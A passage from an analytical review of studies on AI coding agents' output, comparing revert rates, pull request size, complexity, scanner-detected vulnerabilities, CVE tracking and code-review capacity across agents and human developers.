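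On this measure, the choice of agent matters more than whether the author is an agent or a person. The agents' overall revert rate, calculated from Kraishan's figures, is 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for humans. However, Codex wrote three-quarters of the agents' merged pull requests in this comparison, and without Codex the agents' rate is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate. When a study reports only an average for "AI-generated code", the result may mostly reflect one product.

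Other measures also varied widely between agents. Passwords or keys written into the code appeared in 3.3% of the Claude Code pull requests that Kraishan scanned, 0.5% of those by Codex and Cursor, and 2.2% of those by people. Claude Code's typical pull request had four levels of nested code, compared with three for every other group. Its pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for those of other agents. Copilot's pull requests drew the most human reviews, 3.6 on average. AIDev has no review records for the human sample, so Kraishan couldn't compare agents with people on the review measures. Claude Code's results may largely reflect the size of its pull requests.

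Across all the agents, 2.9% of pull requests matched at least one of Kraishan's security patterns, compared with 4.6% of people's. The difference per line was negligible. None of the eight classes of weakness was significantly more common in agents' code, and two were rarer: hardcoded credentials and commands that run text as code.

The revert rates are less reliable than they appear. Kraishan searched later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that mention a revert, so the count may include reverts of other people's changes to that file. The comparison also includes pull requests from outside the shared repositories, which contain only 9,750 by agents. The revert figures cover 17,756 by Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of these came from projects with no human comparison.

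Routine upkeep differed little between files changed by agents and files changed by people. Files that Copilot had changed received fewer later commits than files that people had changed, and Codex, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human level. Kraishan's churn measure divides by size and so favours large pull requests. Claude Code appears to do ten times better than people on this measure, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3, but almost all of the advantage disappears without the division.

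By contrast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues report that Popescu and colleagues compared about 110,000 pull requests and found that less of the agents' code survived and that it changed more after merging. Both results could be right, because Kraishan counted commits, so a one-line correction counts as much as a complete rewrite.

### Size, acceptance and revision

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code to 567 that the same people submitted to the same projects without it. This matching removes some of the differences between contributors.

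The median pull request added 48 lines with Claude Code and 24 without, while deletions were about the same. The median description was 355 words with Claude Code and 56 without. Part of the extra code came from combining several jobs in one pull request. In a hand-sorted sample, 40% of the Claude Code pull requests had more than one purpose, such as adding a feature and its tests, compared with 12% of the others.

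Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. They closed 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests without explanation and cited excessive size for only three.

About 55% of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed no revision, close to the 58.5% for the others. When developers did revise Claude's work, the most common changes were:

- bug fixes (47.7% of revised pull requests)
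- documentation (29.0%)
- restructuring (27.1%)
- code style (23.4%)

A developer found the same set-up code in several parts of a program and moved it into a shared module. In another case, Claude's code gave a warning and carried on when it failed to read or write a file, and a developer changed it to stop when this happened. Claude also helped write 34% of the commits that revised its pull requests, so humans did not make all of these revisions alone.

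Watanabe and colleagues' median of 48 added lines for Claude Code is hard to reconcile with Kraishan's median of 495 changed lines. Watanabe and colleagues measured only the first submission, included less popular projects and stopped in April 2025, two months after Claude Code's release. Even so, the gap is so large that neither figure is a reliable guide to how much Claude Code writes for a typical task.

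Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, from the same Python projects and periods. Overall, they found no significant difference in the number of changed lines. Claude Code and Devin made larger changes than people, while Copilot made smaller ones. After adjusting for differences between projects, the researchers estimated that maintainers merged 84% of Claude Code's pull requests and 43% of Devin's. Maintainers merged about 85% of people's pull requests.

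They also traced later bug fixes back to the commits that had introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests were no more likely than people's to contain such a commit. But in an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits the tracing tool identified had introduced the bug, and the tool missed a third of the commits that had. With that many errors in both groups, the study could easily miss a real difference.

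### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

Individual pull requests may look harmless while a project as a whole becomes harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore examined whole projects. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

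The Cursor study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adopting projects with the change in other projects over the same months. Suppose complexity rises from 100 to 170 in projects that adopt Cursor and from 100 to 120 in similar projects that don't. The estimated effect is 170 ÷ 120, or about 42% more complexity. This estimate is valid only if complexity would have changed in the same way in both groups without Cursor.

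In the first month, adopters added almost four times as many lines as the model predicted they would have without Cursor, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings also rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted longer. The complexity measure adds up the branches and loops in the whole codebase, giving more weight to nested ones.

Both measures are totals, so they normally rise as a project grows. A second analysis, which adjusted for changes in codebase size, found that Cursor had no separate effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from the extra code, at roughly the rate He and colleagues would expect in any project growing that fast. This is some of the best evidence that volume itself is a problem, though most warnings are unrelated to security. The effect on complexity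 is less certain, because the first analysis also adjusted for lines of code, in a different way, and found a 42% increase.

Higher complexity also predicted slower development later. But complexity would have had to rise at least threefold to cancel out the whole gain in speed, so He and colleagues suspect that many developers also stopped using Cursor. If they did, the averages understate the effects of heavy use. Warnings and complexity did rise more in projects where Cursor's users wrote at least 80% of the commits.

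Agarwal and colleagues repeated the study for agents that open their own pull requests, using 518 projects. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 35–43%. In projects with no sign of an earlier AI code editor, the number of lines added each month rose by 77%. Projects that already used such an editor added no more lines than before, yet their complexity still increased. Volume alone can't easily explain that increase, but the agents may not be the cause either, because complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted an agent.

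Neither study found a significant increase in duplicated lines. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers used a tool that usually requires at least ten matching statements in a row, or 100 matching tokens, and would miss most functions that an agent had rewritten with different code.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed the same projects to see whether how a team set up its agents made a difference. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% where the repository had no instructions or settings for AI tools, and by 27% where it did. The instructions may have helped, but teams that write them may also be more careful in general.

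### What selection does to the results

Developers decide which jobs to give an agent, and their choices affect every comparison in these studies. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), new features make up 54% of Claude Code's pull requests in AIDev's smaller set but 33% of Copilot's, which include more bug fixes. This difference in tasks probably explains some of the difference in size between the two agents' pull requests.

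Developers also seem to keep some sensitive work for themselves. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted agents' pull requests by topic and found that documentation, dependency updates and tests were the most common, while credentials and access keys were among the rarest. This could be one reason why Kraishan found fewer passwords in agents' code, since an agent that seldom works on login code has few opportunities to write a password into it.

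Maintainers also filter the code when they decide what to merge. Reverts and later upkeep can only be measured for merged code, and maintainers merged just 43% of Copilot's pull requests in Kraishan's sample, so the worst of Copilot's work probably never entered the upkeep figures. With Codex, developers may do more of the filtering earlier, because they can inspect its code and privately discard a poor attempt before opening a pull request under their own name. Copilot and Devin, which open pull requests from their own accounts, had the two lowest merge rates.

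However, a pull request can be merged without careful review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that only 39.7% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's smaller set received a review or comment from any account other than the author's.

All of these projects are public, and most studies leave out projects with few stars. The projects that adopted Cursor were still small, with a median of three contributors. A company with required reviews and a dedicated testing team might catch more problems, while a private prototype that nobody reviews could accumulate them faster. The results are also old for such a fast-moving technology. AIDev ends in mid-2025 and the Carnegie Mellon data in November 2025, so the differences between the five products may not hold for current versions.

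## Repository studies of vulnerabilities in AI-written code

A project can end up with more vulnerabilities because agents write less secure code than people or because they write more code. A vulnerability rate per line, file or task can reveal the first problem but not the second. Kraishan compared pull requests from five agents with people's and found a negligible difference in vulnerabilities per line, judging by scanner patterns. Other studies have covered more code, publicly reported vulnerabilities or newer models, but usually without a human comparison group.

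### Recognising AI code by its style

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise AI-written code by its style rather than rely on developers to label it. Their data covered every file changed in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories between January 2022 and mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

The researchers then scored the code with five existing detectors of AI-written text. They classified a file as AI-written if the most precise detector gave more than 90% confidence that a model had written it. Otherwise, they averaged all five scores, giving the most precise detector double weight, and classified the file as AI-written if the average reached 0.53.

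This method was tested on about 40,000 files written by people between 2008 and 2010 and the same number written by 11 AI models. It classified 72% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The published figures imply that it labelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written.

That error rate undermines most of the results. In 1,000 files written entirely by people, the method would flag about 290 as AI-written. In the real repositories, it reported 45% for TypeScript and C# but only 25% for Java, which is below the roughly 29% expected if no Java file contained AI code. The paper also estimates AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year.

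Documentation had the highest share of files labelled as AI-written (39%), followed by core program logic (34%), tests (22%) and configuration and data files (10%). These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which lists tests among the places where AI code concentrates and describes core logic as mostly human-written.

Among the vulnerabilities, people had introduced more than three-quarters, according to the detector. Two classes of weakness had an unusually high AI share:

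- CWE-1236 (51%), where a program exports a user's text to a spreadsheet file without neutralising it, so the spreadsheet program may run it as a formula
- CWE-916 (43%), where a program stores passwords with a hash that attackers can compute too quickly

Most of the overrepresented classes involved careless handling of input or risky library functions, and only about 10% involved access control. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that models repeat insecure patterns from their training data, and report finding nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects. If so, a larger volume of AI-written code adds a danger that a count of flaws would not measure, because an attacker who learns to exploit one model's recurring mistake could search for it in every project that uses the model.

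Flaws introduced by AI and by people were about equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. The paper's results on the net effect of AI are contradictory. In one analysis, AI accounted for a larger share of introduced vulnerabilities than of fixes in every programming language. In another, its share of fixes was larger for most of the period.

The abstract also claims that AI-introduced defects persist longer and spread to more files when review is shallow. That would link code volume directly to security, since reviewers with more to read probably read less carefully. But the paper gives no figures on how carefully anyone reviewed the code or how long the defects lasted, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

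### Files that credit an AI tool

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) looked for explicit credits to AI tools, a more reliable sign of authorship. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot" and kept 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. ChatGPT accounted for more than nine in ten of these files. They then dropped files in which the phrase wasn't in a comment and scanned the rest with CodeQL, a static analysis tool.

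CodeQL found 4,241 weaknesses in 861 files and identified none in the other 87.9%. That percentage depends on how long the files are. Joining every ten files into one would make it much lower without changing any code.

Lines per weakness is a better measure of quality, and here the paper's numbers don't fit together. The last column below divides the total lines that Schreiber and Tippe report by the total weaknesses:

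| Tool and language | Files with a weakness | Lines per weakness, as published | Total lines ÷ total weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Python | 16.2% | 399 | 229 |
| ChatGPT, JavaScript | 8.7% | 932 | 271 |
| ChatGPT, TypeScript | 2.5% | 444 | 2,158 |
| Copilot, Python | 18.5% | 1,739 | 163 |
| Copilot, JavaScript | 9.0% | 393 | 320 |
| Copilot, TypeScript | 7.1% | 905 | 776 |

The published figures may be averages across individual files, which a few long files can strongly affect. The totals reverse the ranking of the two tools in all three languages. Schreiber and Tippe suggest that security-conscious teams might prefer Copilot for Python and TypeScript, but the totals favour ChatGPT for both. The ranking of the languages is more consistent. With both tools, Python files were the most likely to contain a weakness and TypeScript files the least likely.

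The totals for the whole sample work out to one weakness per 292 lines, or 3.4 per thousand. Many of these would be of little use to an attacker, since CodeQL also reports mistakes such as failing to close a file. The study also has no human code for comparison. Schreiber and Tippe acknowledge that people who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be less experienced than most, and the files predate today's coding agents.

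CodeQL's 4,241 findings were heavily clustered, with about five in each affected file. If they had fallen at random across the files, only about 55% of files would have had none. Another thousand lines of such code would often add no weaknesses that a scanner can detect and occasionally add many, so multiplying an average density by the number of new lines gives a poor forecast for any single project.

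### New findings and net change

Two studies of agents' pull requests seem to differ on how often agents introduce vulnerabilities. Both used pull requests from AIDev and scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, another static analysis tool.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) selected 675 security-related pull requests by keyword, using an AI model to remove false matches. Semgrep reported 853 new findings. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 pull requests that maintainers had merged or closed without any comments. Of these, 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities.

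| | Security-related pull requests | Pull requests without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 675 | 4,762 |
| Share by Codex | 21% | 96% |
| Programming languages | Several | Python |
| What the researchers counted | New findings | New findings minus fixed ones |
| Pull requests affected | 15.4% had a new finding | 1.5% had a net change |

The total of 853 findings overstates how widespread the problem was. Only 104 of the pull requests had any new findings, and one of them had 109. At least 421 findings, about half the total, came from 15 Copilot pull requests that maintainers rejected. Most of these findings were inefficient regular expressions, text-matching patterns that can run long enough on a specially chosen input to freeze the program.

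Different counting methods explain part of the remaining gap. If an agent replaces one flawed pattern with another that Semgrep also flags, Rabbi and colleagues would count a new finding, while Hasan and colleagues would count no net change. The net count can also be zero when an agent removes a minor flaw and adds a serious one, even though the code is now less secure.

Some of the findings counted as new may predate the pull requests. Hasan and colleagues also ran a code quality tool, which reported that 93.3% of Codex's accepted pull requests introduced a duplicated-code warning and 93.1% fixed one. They attribute such close matches to coincidence. More likely, the agent's edit shifted the duplicated lines, so the comparison counted one old warning as both fixed and introduced. Subtracting fixes from introductions cancels this error. Rabbi and colleagues didn't subtract fixes, so if their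 comparison also treated moved code as new, their total is too high.

The pull requests differed too. Security-related changes often touch login code, file paths and commands, where a scanner has more to flag. A change that nobody discusses is more likely to be routine. Of Codex's merged security pull requests, 12.4% had a new finding, not far below the overall 15.4%, so the choice of agent matters less than it appears to in the table.

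Neither study includes human pull requests, so neither can show whether agents write worse code than people. The studies are more informative about how maintainers filter agents' code. Rabbi and colleagues' figures imply that 51 merged pull requests (14%) had at least one new finding, compared with 13% of rejected ones. Maintainers apparently did little to keep out code that a free scanner would have flagged, although they rejected the worst case.

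Hasan and colleagues also found that 37% of the uncommented pull requests made the code more complex and only 3% made it simpler, so the code becomes harder to follow for anyone searching it for flaws.

### Rates per task

A benchmark by Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, shows a much higher failure rate than the repository scans. Veracode regularly gives AI models programming tasks without mentioning security and scans the answers. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2026, about 44% of tasks produced code with a vulnerability. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks.

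The rate varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the relevant tasks and SQL injection, in which a user's input alters a database command, in 83%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which one user's text runs as code in another user's browser, in only 15%, and log injection, in which a user forges entries in a program's records, in 12%.

The overall 44% therefore depends on the mix of tasks. It also counts a flaw that lets an attacker forge a log entry the same as one that lets an attacker steal a database. The tasks are designed to create opportunities for particular flaws, and most ordinary code has no such opportunity, so the figure doesn't mean that 44% of the files an agent writes are vulnerable. This is one reason Schreiber and Tippe found weaknesses in only 12% of the files they studied.

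By October the failure rate had fallen to 38%. Veracode tested 18 models that time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for the lowest rate, at 27%. But Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that nearly all of the gain came from one kind of flaw. By elimination, that flaw must have been log injection, because the pass rates for cryptography and SQL injection barely moved and the rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%. Veracode also didn't say in its announcement how many tasks tested each kind of flaw, so a shift of a few points is hard to interpret.

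Researchers outside the industry have found similarly high rates. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four Claude models 26 requests designed to invite nine classes of weakness. The share of first drafts with no scanner findings was:

- Opus 4.8: 54%
- Sonnet 4.6: 47%
- Sonnet 5: 35%
- Haiku 4.5: 31%

Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, so newer models aren't always safer. When the models were given the scanners' findings and asked to repair their own code, they removed 57% of the findings on average. But 15–22% of all repairs introduced at least one kind of finding that the original code didn't have.

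These benchmarks measure a rate per task, so they don't account for code volume. A 20-line answer and a 200-line answer score the same if each has one flaw. A rise of about 16% in the number of tasks would cancel out even the improvement from 44% to 38%.

### Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar

Scanner findings may not be real vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts publicly reported vulnerabilities, mostly CVEs, that it traces to AI-written code. The name refers to "vibe coding", or letting an AI system write a program while paying little attention to the code.

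AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours* describes how the Radar traces a reported vulnerability through Git's history to the commit that introduced it, much as Perl and colleagues did for human-written code. The Radar then checks that commit for more than 15 signs of AI tools, such as a bot's email address or a line naming Copilot as co-author. An AI model also verifies the cases on the Radar's list.

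Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the Radar scanned 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI. It classed 43 of them as high or critical. The monthly count rose quickly at the end, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports:

| Month | AI-linked vulnerabilities disclosed |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6 |
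| February 2026 | 15 |
| March 2026 | at least 35 |

Hanqing Zhao, one of the Radar's researchers, warned against treating the count as a ratio. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao said the remaining advisories weren't necessarily about human-written code, because the team just couldn't detect AI involvement in them. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 because most traces of AI were gone. Zhao's team estimated that the true number of AI-linked vulnerabilities was 5 to 10 times its count.

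That would mean roughly 400 to 800 cases. Tracing a flaw normally starts from its fix, and only 24% of the advisories, about 11,200, came with one, so those are the fairest comparison. Confirmed cases make up 0.7% of them, and ten times as many would make up 7%. Even 7% is well below AI's share of new code, but this doesn't show that AI code is safer, because many vulnerabilities take years to come to light. Most of those disclosed in early 2026 were probably in code people wrote before agents were common.

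The count is also skewed toward tools that leave identifiable traces in their work, because a tool that leaves none would never appear, however bad its code. Of the ten recent cases on the Radar's page, eight name Claude Code and two name Devin.

### Worse code, more code or better detection

The monthly count rose nearly sixfold between January and March. Declining code quality is the least likely explanation, because Veracode's average pass rate was 55% in its first report in 2025 and 56% in July 2026.

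Some of the rise must come from volume, since merging more AI-written code will introduce more vulnerabilities even at a constant rate. But agents' pull requests on GitHub took six months, from March to September 2026, to grow about sixfold. A sixfold rise in vulnerabilities from their code in two months would be surprising if volume were the only cause, especially since flaws are usually found some time after the code appears.

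Vulnerability reporting also surged in 2026. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed GitHub advisories published that year by 23 September, compared with 3,376–3,693 in each of the three previous years. That is about four times the earlier pace, and the advisories cover all software, whether written by people or AI. If people are searching harder for vulnerabilities everywhere, they will find more in AI-written code too.

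A single heavily examined project can also noticeably affect a count as small as the Radar's. Five of the ten recent cases on its page are in OpenClaw. Segal and colleagues found 629 reviewed advisories for OpenClaw, more than for any other project but only about 6% of the 2026 total.

More volume and more reporting are therefore the best explanations, but the Radar can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require a count of the AI-written lines in the same projects and an equally thorough search for vulnerabilities in human-written lines of the same age.

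Agents also help remove vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues found signs of agents in commits linked to 469 advisories, and in 448 cases the commit itself credited an agent. These commits were mostly fixes, so they don't show who introduced the flaws. The researchers discarded 29 other advisories because a person's name matched a tool's. The same error could affect any project that searches commits for signs of AI.

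### New entry points, packages and credentials

None of these studies counted a project's endpoints before and after agents started contributing, which would have been a direct test of whether agents enlarge its attack surface.

Wang, Yu and colleagues found that 86.8% of the vulnerabilities they attributed to AI were exploitable over a network, compared with 80.8% of those they attributed to people. The difference could come from errors by the detector that labelled the code, or from what people use AI for. Code labelled as AI-written was most common in TypeScript and C#, which programmers often use for web applications, and flaws in web applications are usually reachable over a network whoever wrote them.

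The Radar's cases include these three openings. In MyTube, a stranger could become an administrator by registering a passkey (a replacement for a password). In Anchorr, a user of the chat service Discord could plant code that retrieved all the program's secrets from one of its endpoints. An OpenClaw plugin was supposed to accept messages only from users on a list, but it accepted messages from unauthorized users when the list was empty.

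Adding packages also enlarges the attack surface, though it barely affects the count of changed lines. Most projects list their packages in a file, so researchers could easily count how many each agent adds, but these studies don't report that number.

Models also sometimes invent package names. Suppose an agent writes code that imports "fast-invoice-parser", a name it made up. If no such package exists, the installation fails and the developer notices. But if an attacker has seen models invent that name and published a malicious package under it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. A scan of the project's own code might find nothing wrong. None of these studies measured how often invented names reach real repositories.

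There is more evidence about leaked credentials. An attacker can use a password or key in public code even if the program has no other flaw. Rabbi and colleagues found 48 new hardcoded credentials in the security-related pull requests, at least 40 of them in rejected pull requests by Copilot. Rejection may not have solved the problem, because anyone can still read a closed pull request on a public project. The owners of any real credentials would have had to replace them, but some may have been test placeholders, which a scanner can't always distinguish from working keys.

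These findings don't establish that agents leak more credentials than people do. In Kraishan's comparison, agents' pull requests contained fewer hardcoded credentials overall than people's, although Claude Code's contained more.

### The missing test of surplus code

No study isolates the effect of surplus code on vulnerabilities. The repository studies scan everything an agent wrote without separating necessary code from surplus code. The benchmarks test whether an answer is insecure, but not whether a shorter answer would have been safer. The Cursor study by He and colleagues comes closest because it linked static analysis warnings to codebase size, but few of those warnings concerned security, and much of the added code may have been necessary.

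The Radar's cases suggest that some serious flaws have little to do with surplus code. One OpenClaw plugin checked a sender's display name, which anyone can change, instead of the sender's permanent ID. The program needed a check there, and a correct one would probably have been no shorter, so telling the agent to write less would not have helped.

A direct test would be fairly simple, because Goel and colleagues have already produced pairs of patches by removing blocks of code that the tests don't require. Security experts could review both versions of each patch without knowing which was which, and researchers could then count the vulnerabilities that disappeared with the removed code. They would also have to count the attacks that the removed code had prevented.

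## How much code people and AI systems can review

A test of that kind would take a lot of experts' reading time, which is already scarce. The third claim about code volume is that as the amount of code grows, a smaller share of it is properly audited. Whether that happens depends on how much reviewers can read before they start to miss things, and on whether AI systems can do part of the reading.

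### Security defects that reviewers catch and miss

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that let one through. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system, where other developers must approve every change. In 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019, they found 516 in which a reviewer pointed out a security defect and the change's author agreed. They also traced 239 security defects discovered after merging to 374 commits that reviewers had approved.

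Paul and colleagues collected the two groups separately, so their figures don't give the overall share of defects that reviewers miss. They do show which kinds tended to get through:

| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition (two operations interfering through bad timing) | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation, such as a wrong buffer size | 65 | 17 |
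| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

A reviewer can spot a dangerous function from one line. To notice a missing permission check, the reviewer has to know who can reach the code and what they should be allowed to do, and that information may be in files the patch doesn't touch.

Paul and colleagues' method of finding defects probably exaggerates the contrast. To find defects that reviewers had caught, they searched review comments for words such as "race", "leak" and "strcpy" (a C function that can overwrite memory), which favours defects with a standard name. They counted a defect as missed only if somebody later reported it as a security problem. A call to strcpy that a reviewer overlooked and nobody later reported wouldn't appear in the table.

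The researchers then modelled which features of a review went with catching the defect. They reported odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that reviewers were more likely to catch the defect as the feature increased:

| Feature of the review | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change fixes a bug | 4.55 |
| Reviewer did a larger share of the file's earlier reviews | 1.83 |
| File is more complex | 1.12 |
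| Review takes longer | 1.01 |
| Reviewer has done more reviews overall | 0.99 |
| File has more earlier commits | 0.97 |
| Change touches more directories | 0.76 |

These numbers can't be ranked by size because their units differ. One more directory is a much bigger change than one more earlier review. The number of directories was the best predictor in the model.

Paul and colleagues kept only the number of directories in the model because it was closely correlated with the numbers of changed lines and files. The result for directories therefore partly reflects the size of the change. If each additional directory multiplies the odds of catching a defect by 0.76, the odds for a change to five directories are about a third of those for a change to one (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33). Reviewers with a 50% chance of catching a defect in the smaller change would have about a 25% chance in the larger one.

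Adding reviewers made no significant difference. Reviewers who had done many reviews were slightly less likely to catch a defect, and Paul and colleagues suspect fatigue or haste. If they are right, agents could make this worse by giving the same reviewers more to read. When an agent writes a new feature that spans eight directories and a busy reviewer has rarely reviewed those files, the review would combine most of the conditions under which Chromium OS reviewers missed defects.

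### The advice to review a few hundred lines at a time

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. The usual source is a 2006 study in which SmartBear, a company that sells review software, analyzed about 2,500 reviews by some 50 developers at Cisco. The study also advised reviewing no more than about 500 lines an hour. That limit is well above the pace of the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, in which a small team went through code together at roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour.

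In the Cisco data, reviewers of larger changes reported fewer defects per thousand lines. Fatigue could explain this, since a reviewer who finds two defects and then loses concentration reports 10 per thousand lines on a 200-line change but 2 per thousand on a 1,000-line change. Large changes may also contain a lot of mechanical code with few defects to find, such as a function renamed in 80 places. The study couldn't separate these explanations because nobody knew how many defects the code had.

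The advice is therefore a sensible rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold. Splitting a 1,000-line change into five parts leaves the same amount of code to read, and a flaw that depends on code in two of the parts may become harder to see.

### Signs of strain

Pull requests are getting larger. Cursor reports that the share with at least 1,000 changed lines rose from 8% in January 2025 to 13.9% in May 2026. The median size among its users has also more than doubled since the first week of January, according to Cursor (2026). DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives a smaller rise, from a median of 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That is a 64% increase, well short of the near doubling claimed in the title. DX sells tools for measuring programmers' work, so its customers may not be typical.

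A 72-line pull request is still easy to read in one sitting, so most of the strain on reviewers must come from the number of pull requests and from the very large ones.

*The Big Bang* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives the most dramatic example. A financial services company that adopted Cursor went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000, and soon had a million lines waiting for review. These figures are at least consistent with each other. If reviewers kept reading 25,000 lines a month, the backlog would grow by 225,000 a month and pass a million in about four and a half months. But the article doesn't name the company, and the figures come from the head of StackHawk, a security start-up that was working with the company and would benefit from alarm about unreviewed code.

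Open-source maintainers can refuse to review outside code. The whiteboard company Tldraw stopped taking outside contributions in January 2026, after its founder decided that many of the contributors were probably bots.

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had trouble with security reports rather than code. The project used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities. AI tools made it easy to submit long, plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist, and somebody had to investigate each one. LWN, a Linux news site, describes how curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked reporters to declare their use of AI, then tried bans and public shaming. None of these measures worked well enough, and curl ended the payments in January 2026.

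Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes the reports changing around March from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos". The workload remained, because a good report needs a fix, a test and an announcement, while a maintainer can sometimes dismiss a bad one in minutes.

Programmers disagree about how coding agents affect review. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and used AI models to sort the arguments in a sample of 3,100. Some writers think review is now the bottleneck, some think AI can do it instead, and some worry that people who stop reviewing will stop understanding their own programs. These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools and some possibly written by AI. The researchers used them to build a theory that agents can make software better or worse,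 depending on a team's expertise and how it organises review.

In the paper's GitHub data, more than half of the agents' pull requests that maintainers merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had launched the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

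### How a backlog grows

If a team's reviewers can carefully read 6,000 lines a week, and its programmers and agents submit 15,000, the backlog grows by 9,000 lines a week. If the agents then write more concisely and the total falls by 30%, to 10,500 lines, the backlog still grows by 4,500 lines a week.

| | No cut | 30% cut | 60% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines submitted per week | 15,000 | 10,500 | 6,000 |
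| Lines waiting after 12 weeks | 108,000 | 54,000 | 0 |
| Wait for a new pull request after 12 weeks | 18 weeks | 9 weeks | None |

The cut that would stop the backlog from growing is:

required cut = 1 − (lines reviewed ÷ lines submitted) = 1 − (6,000 ÷ 15,000) = 60%

Cutting finished patches by even 30% is ambitious, since Goel and colleagues found that only about 11% of the blocks in the average agent-written patch were unneeded. A 30% cut may also save less than 30% of the reading time, because repetitive surplus code is often quicker to read than the rest.

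Few teams would let a pull request wait for 18 weeks. Most would merge some code unread or read everything faster. If the reviewers take 20 hours to read 6,000 lines, they are reading 300 lines an hour. To read 15,000 lines in the same time, they would have to read 750 an hour, well above SmartBear's limit. After the 30% cut, they would have to read 525 an hour, which is close to the limit. Writing less code would help this team a lot, but the team would also need more reviewers, fewer features or some way to read faster.

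### AI systems that audit code

The best reply to the worry about review is that AI systems can now do some of the reading. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

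Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself, using Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
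| Patched | 629 |

The AI system cleared the backlog of unread code, but many of the flaws it found remained unfixed. The 94.2% confirmation rate is high, but outside firms had checked only a sixth of the findings, and maintainers had patched an eighth of those they received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. It describes human triage as the step that limits the whole process, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

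Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmation rate counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix as confirmed findings. The firms prioritized findings that looked serious, so the remaining 31,590 may be less reliable.

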